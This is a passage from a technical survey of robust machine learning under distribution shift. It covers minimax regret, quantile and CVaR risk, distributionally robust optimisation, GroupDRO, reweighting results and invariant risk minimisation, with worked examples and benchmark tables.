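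$$R_e(f) = \sigma_e^2 + \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X)-f_e(X))^2\big].$$

In a given environment, the noise term is the same for every model, so no choice of model can reduce it. It can still determine which environment has the highest risk. Under the worst-case rule, a hospital with unreliable records can therefore determine which model is chosen, even when every model performs about as well there as it could. Regret subtracts the lowest achievable risk in each environment, which cancels the noise term.

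*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with two distributions, one without noise and one with a lot. The worst-case rule chooses a model with a worst regret of 0.21, while the minimax regret rule chooses one with a worst regret of 0.03. The paper adds that the second model need not be better under both distributions. Similarly, Q has a lower worst regret than R, but R is 4 points better in C.

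One drawback of regret, which the other four rules don't share, is that adding a model nobody would use can change the choice. Suppose an engineer adds a model S with errors of 60% in A, 60% in B and 4% in C. S is a bad product, but it reduces the lowest error in C from 18% to 4%, which raises Q's regret there from 4 points to 18. R's worst regret is still 14, so the company switches from Q to R. The company should settle which models count as available before it calculates regret. A model that works only in C is a fair benchmark only if the company could deploy it there.

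Regret can also take a lot of computation to minimise. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that with several training environments, minimising worst-case regret becomes NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time) if builders restrict the possible targets with general convex constraints. The paper proposes a reward measure that, like regret, reduces the effect of unequal noise, but that builders can optimise efficiently.

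More recent work applies both rules to other kinds of model. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) trains random forests, which average many decision trees, to minimise the highest risk over the training environments, and extends some of its theory to regret. If inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the noise variance is constant, a model's highest risk over the training environments is also its highest over all environments whose $f_e$ is a weighted average of the training environments' functions. This holds because a model's squared distance from a weighted average of functions is never more than its largest squared distance from one of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the regret rule to train agents.

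### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood and colleagues turned the quantile rule into a training method. They argue that a model with low average risk can still fail in a large share of environments, while training for the worst case gives up too much accuracy to guard against rare events. Eastwood's later thesis, *Shift happens*, describes the aim as models that perform well with a chosen probability.

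The method computes the model's risk, meaning its average loss, in each of the $m$ training environments. It fits a smooth curve to these $m$ values to estimate the model's *risk distribution*, finds the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution, and adjusts the model to lower that quantile. It only has to estimate the distribution of the risk, which is a single number in each environment.

The smoothing matters because a plain count of the training risks gives zero probability to any risk above the largest. Eastwood and colleagues put a small bell curve around each training risk and add the curves together, so the estimate has a tail beyond the largest risk. The width of the curves is in effect an assumption about how much worse than the training environments a new one might be, although the method sets it with a standard statistical formula.

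With few environments, the smoothing can change which model is chosen. A simpler version of the method fits one normal curve to the risks, so the quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the three models above, the two-thirds quantiles become 26% for P, 17% for Q and 18% for R. The choice is therefore Q, whereas it was P under the plain count. For $\alpha$ above about 0.70, the choice is R, because its risk doesn't vary.

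The guarantee has the form

$$\sup_f\big|\,q_{\alpha-\epsilon_2}(f)-\hat q_\alpha(f)\,\big|\le\epsilon_1,$$

where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the estimated quantile. This is the bound from the previous section, with $\epsilon_1$ for the limited number of samples per environment and $\epsilon_2$ for the limited number of environments. The second is an error in the probability itself. If $\epsilon_2$ is 0.2, a model that the builders trained to stay below some risk in 90% of environments may do so in only 70%.

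The number of environments has to be large. If a model is fixed in advance, and $m$ environments and then one more are drawn from the same distribution, each of the $m+1$ is equally likely to have the highest risk (ignoring ties). The model's risk is therefore higher in the new environment than in all the others with probability $1/(m+1)$, which is 25% for $m=3$ and 1% for $m=99$. For a model trained on those $m$ environments, the probability is usually higher, because training lowers its risk there in particular.

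Eastwood and colleagues checked the method on simulated data where they knew the true quantiles. With 1,000 environments of 200,000 samples each, training for a given quantile produced the lowest risk at that quantile. The estimated quantiles were less accurate with fewer environments.

For real use, they suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, labelling data from all of them, training at the desired $\alpha$ and then deploying nationwide. Random selection would largely meet the assumption that training and future environments come from one distribution. They concede that the assumption rarely holds in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals would remain a problem. A high $\alpha$ also doesn't guarantee an acceptable risk, because $\alpha$ is the probability that the risk stays below a certain level, and that level could still be too high for clinical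 use.

### Experiments with the quantile rule

The experiments date from 2022, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between training rules are still informative. In the iWildCam dataset, the task is to identify 182 animal species in photographs. Each automatic camera is an environment, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the loss on the test cameras. This loss is not an error rate, so it can be above 1.

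| Training | Mean | 0.25 quantile | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| $\alpha=0.25$ | 2.03 | 0.46 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| $\alpha=0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
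| $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

High values of $\alpha$ reduced the worst loss, from 5.25 to 3.55 at $\alpha = 0.99$. GroupDRO's worst loss on the test cameras was 5.54, higher than with ordinary training, even though GroupDRO trains for the worst case.

The link between $\alpha$ and the matching quantile is weaker in these results than in theory. If it held exactly, each quantile column would have its lowest value in the row with the same $\alpha$. This happens at 0.90 and 0.99 but not at the three lower levels, and training for the 0.25 quantile gave a worse 0.25 quantile than ordinary training did. The method also lowered the mean, although it does not aim to. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that they were harder than the training cameras. If they were harder, the method was useful even though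 the assumption behind its guarantee failed in this experiment.

On molecular data with 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments, training at $\alpha=0.99$ reduced the worst test loss from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean loss rose slightly from 0.051 to 0.053. These environments have 3.6 samples each on average, so one or two molecules could account for the worst loss. The 0.99 quantile is less sensitive to individual molecules, and it fell only from 0.49 to 0.46.

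DomainBed, a standard collection of image benchmarks, has only four or six environments per dataset, too few to compare quantiles, so Eastwood and colleagues report averages. Their method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for CORAL, a method that makes the features from different environments statistically similar.

They also used coloured digits. A red digit belonged to the class 0–4 with probability 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, while the digit's shape indicated the correct class 75% of the time in all three. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy in the test environment. The quantile method reached 71.4% when it started from an ordinarily trained model and 53.4% when it started from random weights. A model that received only grey digits reached 72.1%.

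The guarantee cannot explain this success, because nobody would expect a 10% environment after seeing only 80% and 90%. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the smoothed quantile penalises any difference in risk between the training environments, so the model relies on shape instead of colour. This works in the test environment under a different assumption, that whatever predicts equally well in both training environments will also do so there.

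*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) uses CVaR instead of a quantile. It builds on anchor regression, which uses a recorded variable, such as the site or season, to protect predictions against shifts related to that variable.

### One model with an adjustable level of caution

All these rules require somebody to choose $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or the probabilities, and the model's builders may be the wrong people to do it. They have the training data, but the user knows the local patients and bears the consequences of errors. Singh and colleagues point out that consulting users during development can be slow or impossible, and that a model built for one user's preferences may not suit another. They propose *imprecise risk optimisation*, which trains one model and lets the user set the level of caution at deployment.

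The model takes $\lambda$ as an input alongside the image. If the user sets $\lambda = 0$, it should give the predictions of a model trained for the lowest average risk, and at $\lambda = 1$ it should give those of a model trained for the worst case. With the three models above, the ideal version would make the same predictions as Q when $\lambda$ is below 4/9 and the same predictions as R when it is above.

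Training has to serve all these users at once. At each step the algorithm samples several values of $\lambda$ and, for each, calculates CVaR over the training environments and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. It then looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, because fixed weights would favour some users over others. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitably small step against this combined gradient improves the result for every $\lambda$, until no step can improve them all. In practice they search only among weights that follow a beta distribution, so this property holds approximately.

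They also bound the extra risk to a user whose $\lambda$ the builders did not know, by a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}+1/\sqrt{m}$ for $n$ samples per environment and $m$ sampled values of $\lambda$. The proof requires risks to be combined linearly, but CVaR with $\lambda$ above zero, like the maximum, is not linear. The bound therefore doesn't strictly cover the method they tested.

Their main measure of success is *maximum regret over preferences*, which is the largest gap, across all values of $\lambda$, between the model's CVaR and that of a model trained specifically for that $\lambda$. This measure and worst-case regret over environments can favour different models. In the example, Q has the lowest worst-case regret over environments, but its maximum regret over preferences is 4 points, for the most cautious users, while R's is 3.3 points, for users who care only about the average. R would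 therefore be the best fixed choice by this measure.

The first test used simulated data with 250 training and 250 test environments. The relation between input and output was positive in about half of them and negative in the rest. The adjustable model had a maximum regret of 0.87, compared with 6.18 for a fixed model trained for the average, 2.01 for one trained for the worst case and 1.97 for one trained for a range of settings. A second comparison used only models with an adjustable $\lambda$. The maximum regret was 0.56 for the new algorithm and between 0.94 and 1.79 for versions with fixed weights on the different settings.

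The other test predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. The four seasons of one year were the training environments, and those of the next year were the test environments. Maximum regret was 0.42 for the new algorithm, 0.66 for a fixed worst-case model and 4.81 for a fixed average-case model. An adjustable model trained with uniform weights had a maximum regret of 0.72, no better than the fixed worst-case model, so the choice of training weights seems to matter as well as the extra input. At high $\lambda$, the new model did better than models trained for that setting alone. Singh and colleagues explain that a model trained only for high $\lambda$ does not use the data from easy environments, while the adjustable model can learn from that data when it is trained for other settings.

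The method needs more computation, because the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of sampled values of $\lambda$, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. It also cannot produce a model suited to environments unlike any in training. On coloured digits, when colour was related to the label in nearly the same way in every training environment, the method reached 28.4% accuracy after that relationship was reversed, about the same as ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when Singh and colleagues added a penalty for differences in risk between environments.

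### Whether users can state a preference

Singh and colleagues admit that users may find it hard to say how cautious they are, and that it remains unclear which $\lambda$ suits a particular deployment environment. For example, few doctors would know whether they wanted $\lambda = 0.5$, which means minimising the average risk over the worst half of the training environments.

The setting $\lambda$ also represents only an attitude to risk, not a belief about which environment is likely. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that her hospital resembles A, with B and C equally likely otherwise. Her best model is P, with an expected error of 8.2% against 11.4% for Q. No value of $\lambda$ gives her P, because $\lambda$ changes only how much weight the bad environments receive, starting from equal weights.

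Singh and colleagues considered letting users set a weight for each environment, which would solve this. They rejected the idea because the weights are hard to interpret and users might put most weight on the easy environments. But favouring an easy environment is a mistake only if the user has no reason to expect that environment. A hospital that knows its own patients could well find the weights easier to choose than $\lambda$.

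In Singh and colleagues' experiment on coloured digits with ten training environments, the user in effect still supplies knowledge of the deployment environment by choosing $\lambda$. The method reached 95.8% accuracy at one extreme of the colour relation with a low $\lambda$, and 70.3% at the other with a high $\lambda$. They advise a low setting when the user expects an environment like most of those in training. The fixed models in the comparison were not adjusted in this way.

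*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) offers a different setting for controlling the size of the candidate set. For each input, its method gives every class a lower and an upper probability, based on all the models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. The setting ranges from allowing every probability to keeping only the best-fitting predictions. It may be easier to explain than $\lambda$, but it is based on fit to the training data. Both models in the red pixel example fit those data perfectly, so no value of the setting would exclude the bad one.

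Users who can state their beliefs only roughly could report a set of distributions. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) adapts scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities, to such forecasts. This would help elicit users' beliefs about the environment, but not how cautious they want to be.

To set the level of caution, the company would probably do better to ask about consequences than about $\lambda$. Suppose a hospital group has sites like A, B and C. The company could tell the group that, compared with Q, model R makes 8 more errors per hundred patients at the first site and 6 more at the second, but 4 fewer at the third, and ask which model it prefers. The group can answer without knowing what a quantile is.

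## Protecting against a range of distributions

The worst-case rule is easy to apply to a few finished models and three named environments. It is harder when the candidate set is infinite and the builders want to train a model for its worst member. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) covers the methods for doing this. They aim to solve

$$\min_f \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f),$$

where the supremum is the highest risk that any distribution in the candidate set $\mathcal{Q}$ produces or approaches.

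*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance always includes some that past data would rule out, because very different distributions can share both. Later work therefore often used the set of all distributions within a chosen distance, or *radius*, of the training data.

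### The training loop

Training has four steps:

1. Choose the candidate set.
2. Holding the model fixed, find the distribution in the set with the highest risk.
3. Update the model to reduce its risk under that distribution.
4. Return to step 2, because the updated model may have a different worst distribution.

We can think of an adversary as carrying out step 2. This step takes little compute when the set contains only reweightings of the training examples. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) shows that the gradient of the worst-case loss is an average of the examples' gradients under the adversary's weights. Step 3 can then be an ordinary training step on a sample in which hard examples appear more often.

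### Sets that reweight the training examples

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the adversary's problem in terms of a weight $w_i$ for each of the $N$ training examples. The weight is the density ratio at that example, here for the input and label together:

$$\sup_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i = 1,\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi(w_i)\le r.$$

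Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $r$ is the radius, and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$ that penalises weights far from 1. Choosing $\phi(w)=w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A simpler constraint is to cap each weight. If the cap is 5, the worst case is the average loss over the fifth of the examples with the highest loss, which is CVaR over examples instead of environments.

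Suppose a mammogram classifier has an error rate of 5% on the 90% of cases with ordinary tissue and 45% on the 10% with very dense tissue (invented numbers). Its average error is 9%. If the adversary may upweight any example fivefold, it upweights the 9% of cases that the model gets wrong, and the worst-case error is 45%, which equals the error rate for dense tissue only by coincidence. If the adversary may reweight only whole groups, by the same factor, it can raise dense tissue from 10% to 50% of cases, and the worst-case error is $0.5\times 5+0.5\times 45=25\%$.

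The first target is a hospital whose patients are selected for being misdiagnosed by this particular model. The second is a hospital with many dense-tissue patients, which is much easier to imagine.

Now compare a second classifier that is wrong 10% of the time in both groups.

| | Average error | Worst case, any example up to fivefold | Worst case, whole groups up to fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
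| Uneven classifier (5% and 45%) | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| Even classifier (10% and 10%) | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Hu and colleagues prove that when an adversary can reweight single examples within a divergence set, worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as average error, as long as the worst case is below 100%. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by treating them differently, and the worst case depends only on how many there are. Builders who use the set to choose between classifiers will therefore pick the one that is best on the training distribution, even though the set was meant to protect against shift.

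In practice, builders train with a smooth loss instead of counting errors. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that DRO then behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers such as mislabelled images. They conclude that classifiers need a more structured set of distributions, for example one that reweights groups. When the task is to predict a number, however, the same loss usually applies in training and in use, so a steeper loss can provide real protection.

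### Sets that also move examples

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the lowest average penalty for moving probability to turn one into the other, where the penalty depends on how far the probability moves. A Wasserstein set can therefore include distributions that give probability to inputs nobody observed.

Suppose a model classifies masses by a single score and is right on every training example, but 10% of the examples lie 0.05 from its decision boundary and the rest lie much further away. Reweighting the examples cannot raise the error rate above zero, because the model gets all of them right. Moving the close examples over the boundary changes the score by just over $0.1\times 0.05=0.005$ when averaged over all examples, so a Wasserstein set with a radius just above 0.005 has a worst-case error of at least 10%.

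Searching over all such distributions directly is usually infeasible. Phan, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, give the equivalent form that earlier work derived:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le r} R_Q(f)=\inf_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{\eta r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(f;z')-\eta\,c(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z$ is an input with its label, $c(z,z')$ is the transport cost of moving it to $z'$, and $\eta$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The adversary now moves each example separately, to wherever the increase in loss most exceeds the penalty $\eta c(z,z')$. Phan and colleagues assign infinite transport cost to changing a label, and move each input only within a small ball around its original position.

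With a radius of zero, the set contains only the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that with a large enough radius, the set contains every distribution on the possible inputs, and the worst case is the single worst input. Between these extremes, the protection depends on whether the distance reflects realistic changes. An image from another scanner may differ greatly in every pixel and still show the same mass, so a small ball in pixel space could easily exclude it.

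### How knowledge shrinks the set

The uneven classifier's worst-case error falls from 45% to 25% if the builders know that only the mix of tissue types can change. It falls to 13% if they also know that dense tissue makes up at most 20% of cases in any hospital that might buy the product. The model is the same in all three calculations.

Other kinds of knowledge define other sets of distributions. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) keeps only distributions within a Wasserstein radius of both of two estimates of the target distribution. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) describes possible shifts with a few adjustable parameters and searches for the settings where an already trained model performs worst. Knowledge can also make a set larger in some directions. According to *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset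 Shift* (2020), some methods use a causal model and allow changes of any strength to chosen parts of it, so their sets need not be centred on the training distribution.

### Protecting the worst group

GroupDRO's candidate set contains every mixture of the known training groups. A mixture's risk never exceeds the highest risk among its groups, so the method only has to minimise the highest group risk. In the illustration, this would mean minimising the 45% error on dense tissue, however common such tissue might become.

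Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets with a known shortcut feature, with one group for each combination of label and feature. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and most waterbirds have a water background. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training examples in Waterbirds, 1,387 of 162,770 in CelebA and 1,521 of 206,175 in MultiNLI.

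The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it increases a group's weight in proportion to the exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model using the new weights. This took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The training examples need group labels, but the model does not receive them once deployed.

| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling of groups | Worst group, GroupDRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, GroupDRO |
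|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

These accuracies were measured in 2019 with models of that time. Sampling the groups equally achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such a weighting may not exist for them.

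### Group methods in 2025 and 2026

GroupDRO still does well on these benchmarks. *SAGE* (2026) lists GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy as 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. DFR, which uses group-labelled data to retrain only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, has 92.9% and 88.3%. The benchmarks have hardly changed, since *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also tests on both.

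Group labels are expensive, and builders may not know which groups matter. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that try to find hard examples without group labels. JTT trains a simple model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. LfF trains two models at once, and the second gives more weight to examples the first does poorly on.

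Most such methods still need group labels for a validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts JTT and DFR in this category. Without these labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6% in the *SAGE* comparison, below the 47.8% for ordinary training in the 2019 experiment.

Newer methods have better reported results. DISC reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds without group labels in the *SAGE* comparison, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than JTT without using group labels in training or validation. It helps to check how each comparison chose its final models, though, because *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected them by worst-group accuracy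 for every method, including those that train without group labels. Group labels can also be inferred automatically, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that GroupDRO and other corrections generally did worse with inferred labels than with true ones.

The evidence is weaker when the target is a new environment rather than a new mixture of old groups. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) reproduces older results for the iWildCam animal photographs. On new cameras, GroupDRO scored 23.9 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts every species equally, while ordinary training scored 31.0. Their plain accuracy was about the same. On PovertyMap, which uses satellite images to predict wealth in countries absent from training, the correlation between predicted and true wealth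 in the worst subpopulation was 0.39 for GroupDRO and 0.45 for ordinary training. A new camera or country need not resemble any mixture of the old ones, so the candidate set may not have contained the target.

### When the model fits every training example

Reweighting has no obvious purpose if the model makes no errors on the training data, because the loss is then near zero under any weights. Sagawa and colleagues had this problem with standard settings. On CelebA, GroupDRO and ordinary training each fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, and each had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

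*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights can have no effect on the final model. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) When a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained by gradient descent on squared error, each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights affect only the size of those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits all the labels, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at the same model. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of digits, five zeros and a one, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

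They extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that a weak penalty on the parameters doesn't help. If the training loss with the penalty still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so a penalty must make the model noticeably worse on the training data to be useful.

Sagawa and colleagues had already found that this works. With a much stronger penalty on CelebA, neither method could fit all the training data, and the two made different errors. Ordinary training made many of its errors on the rare group and had a worst-group test accuracy of 37.8%, while GroupDRO reached 86.7%. Because small groups are easier to overfit, they also tried adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from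 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The theorem is limited to linear or extremely wide networks trained for a very long time. With standard settings on Waterbirds, GroupDRO had a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9% against 60.0% for ordinary training, even though both fitted the training data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as starting from a better pretrained model, using a loss that demands larger margins for small groups, or replacing the usual loss with one whose solution does depend on the weights. They think stopping training early is not enough, because earlier studies of real applications found no significant improvement even with early stopping.

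### The size of the set and the cost of caution

The radius $r$ has a large effect on the result, but any particular value is hard to justify. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe statistical ways to choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability. The true distribution here is the one that generated the data, so this radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from a radius that represents a real change between training and use, which should not shrink with more data. In the terms used earlier, the first radius covers data uncertainty and the second covers deployment uncertainty.

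If the set of distributions is too large, the model becomes conservative to protect against targets that will never occur. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) acknowledge that their method gives up some average performance to do better on the hardest cases, and that it is not guaranteed to beat ordinary training on shifts other than the worst one. They argue that the drop in average performance is small when very large losses are rare.

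Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the target distribution. In the illustration, the even classifier has a lower error than the uneven one only if dense tissue makes up more than 12.5% of cases. A company that expects the training share of 10% would lose one percentage point of accuracy by choosing the even classifier, while one that expects 50% would gain 15 points. In the 2019 experiments, GroupDRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points.

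### Inputs that never occurred in training

Reweighting the training data cannot give positive probability to an input that is absent from it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a Kullback–Leibler set excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to points the central distribution does not cover. In the red pixel example, reweighting the training photos would never produce a yellow pixel.

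*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for two versions of Waterbirds. In the first, 95% of the training birds have the typical background. In the second, all of them do, so there are no waterbirds on land to upweight. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% in the first version to 46.4% in the second for ordinary training, from 73.1% to 58.0% for DRO with CVaR over examples, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for LfF. The two reweighting methods still did better than ordinary training, possibly because the background is less obvious in some photographs, but they misclassified about 40% of the worst group.

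Wasserstein sets can include inputs absent from the training data, but only those close to the training inputs unless the radius is large. For more distant inputs, builders need other data, a model pretrained on such data, or an assumption about how the prediction rule extends to them.

### A target known only to be diverse

Loukas and colleagues drop the assumption that the target is close to the training distribution. They assume that the builders know the range of possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$, that the correct label for each input is fixed, and that the target is spread widely over $\mathcal{X}$. They measure spread by entropy, which is highest for the uniform distribution $u$, and require

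$$H(Q)\ \ge\ H(u)-\gamma.$$

A target that is uniform over half of the range has $\gamma=\log 2$, or about 0.69. This candidate set is a Kullback–Leibler set of radius $\gamma$ centred on the uniform distribution instead of the training distribution. By the argument of Hu and colleagues, the classifier with the lowest error under the uniform distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error over the set.

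Loukas and colleagues prove a related result about the choice of training data. If builders can reach the same error, below one half, on any training distribution, then uniform training data gives the best worst-case guarantee. With any other distribution, some inputs are rare in training, and the same training error could hide errors over a larger part of the range. The builders don't need to know $\gamma$ to follow this advice, but the strength of the guarantee depends on it. For a classifier with error $\varepsilon$ under the uniform distribution, the worst-case error is at most

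$$\min\left\{\frac{\gamma+\log 2}{-\log \varepsilon},\ \ \varepsilon+\sqrt{\gamma/2}\right\}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\gamma=\log 2$, the bound is 30%, and the exact worst case is about 28%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. If the target may be confined to half the range of each of ten independent features, it can occupy as little as 1/1,024 of the space, and $\gamma$ is $10\log 2$. A classifier with 0.1% error under the uniform distribution could then be wrong on every target case.

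Uniform training data is rarely available, so Loukas and colleagues estimate the density of the training inputs and give more weight to examples in sparse regions, capping the largest weights. On new iWildCam cameras, this raised the macro F1 score from 31.0 to 31.5, and the best of several variants reached 35.5. On coloured digits with the colour relation reversed, accuracy rose from 10% to 37% when they also chose the model whose weights had moved least from their starting values. The uncertainty was about 11 points, and the result is still far below the 72.1% achieved by the model given only grey digits.

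The method fails when the density estimate is poor, which happened on some datasets. It also cannot supply inputs missing from the training data. Because it is a form of reweighting, the result of Zhai and colleagues applies to it too.

As with equal probabilities for the hospitals, what counts as uniform depends on how the builders describe the possibilities. If the diameters of masses are spread evenly between 0 and 4 cm, half of the masses are smaller than 2 cm across. If their volumes are spread evenly over the same range of sizes, only one in eight is that small. The choice matters more for images, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels are noise. Builders therefore have to decide which representation of a mammogram to use when making the target diverse.

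## Relying on relations that stay the same across training environments

Methods that protect against a range of distributions mostly cover targets that resemble the training data. Builders with data from several environments can try to cover targets that are less like it. They can look for a relation between features and label that stayed the same across those environments, and train a model that uses only that relation.

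Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are in pastures, and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable clue. Shuffling all the photographs together discards this information.

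The argument for this approach has four premises:

1. Some relation between features and label holds in every environment, including the one where the model will be used.
2. Whatever will vary in deployment also varies between the training environments.
3. The training data are enough to identify the stable relation.
4. A model that uses only the stable relation is accurate enough.

If all four are true, the model can succeed even in an environment unlike any mixture of the training environments, whereas GroupDRO cannot guarantee success there.

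### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the coloured digits that Eastwood and colleagues later used. They labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as "0–4" or "5–9", then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

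| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Predicting the label from colour alone is correct 85% of the time on the pooled training data, so a model that minimises training error will use colour. The example favours the argument because its designers kept the relation between shape and label stable across the training environments and varied the relation between colour and label.

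### Four methods

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, searches for a set of input variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. To test a set, it fits a separate regression in each environment. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the method provably finds the stable relation if the data are Gaussian, the causal relations are linear and the environments differ in certain ways. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not.

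*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) learns its own features. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best one for the given features in every training environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the same features must imply the same expected label in each of them. Shape meets this condition, but colour doesn't, because a red digit has the "5–9" label with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

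The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big\|^2 .$$

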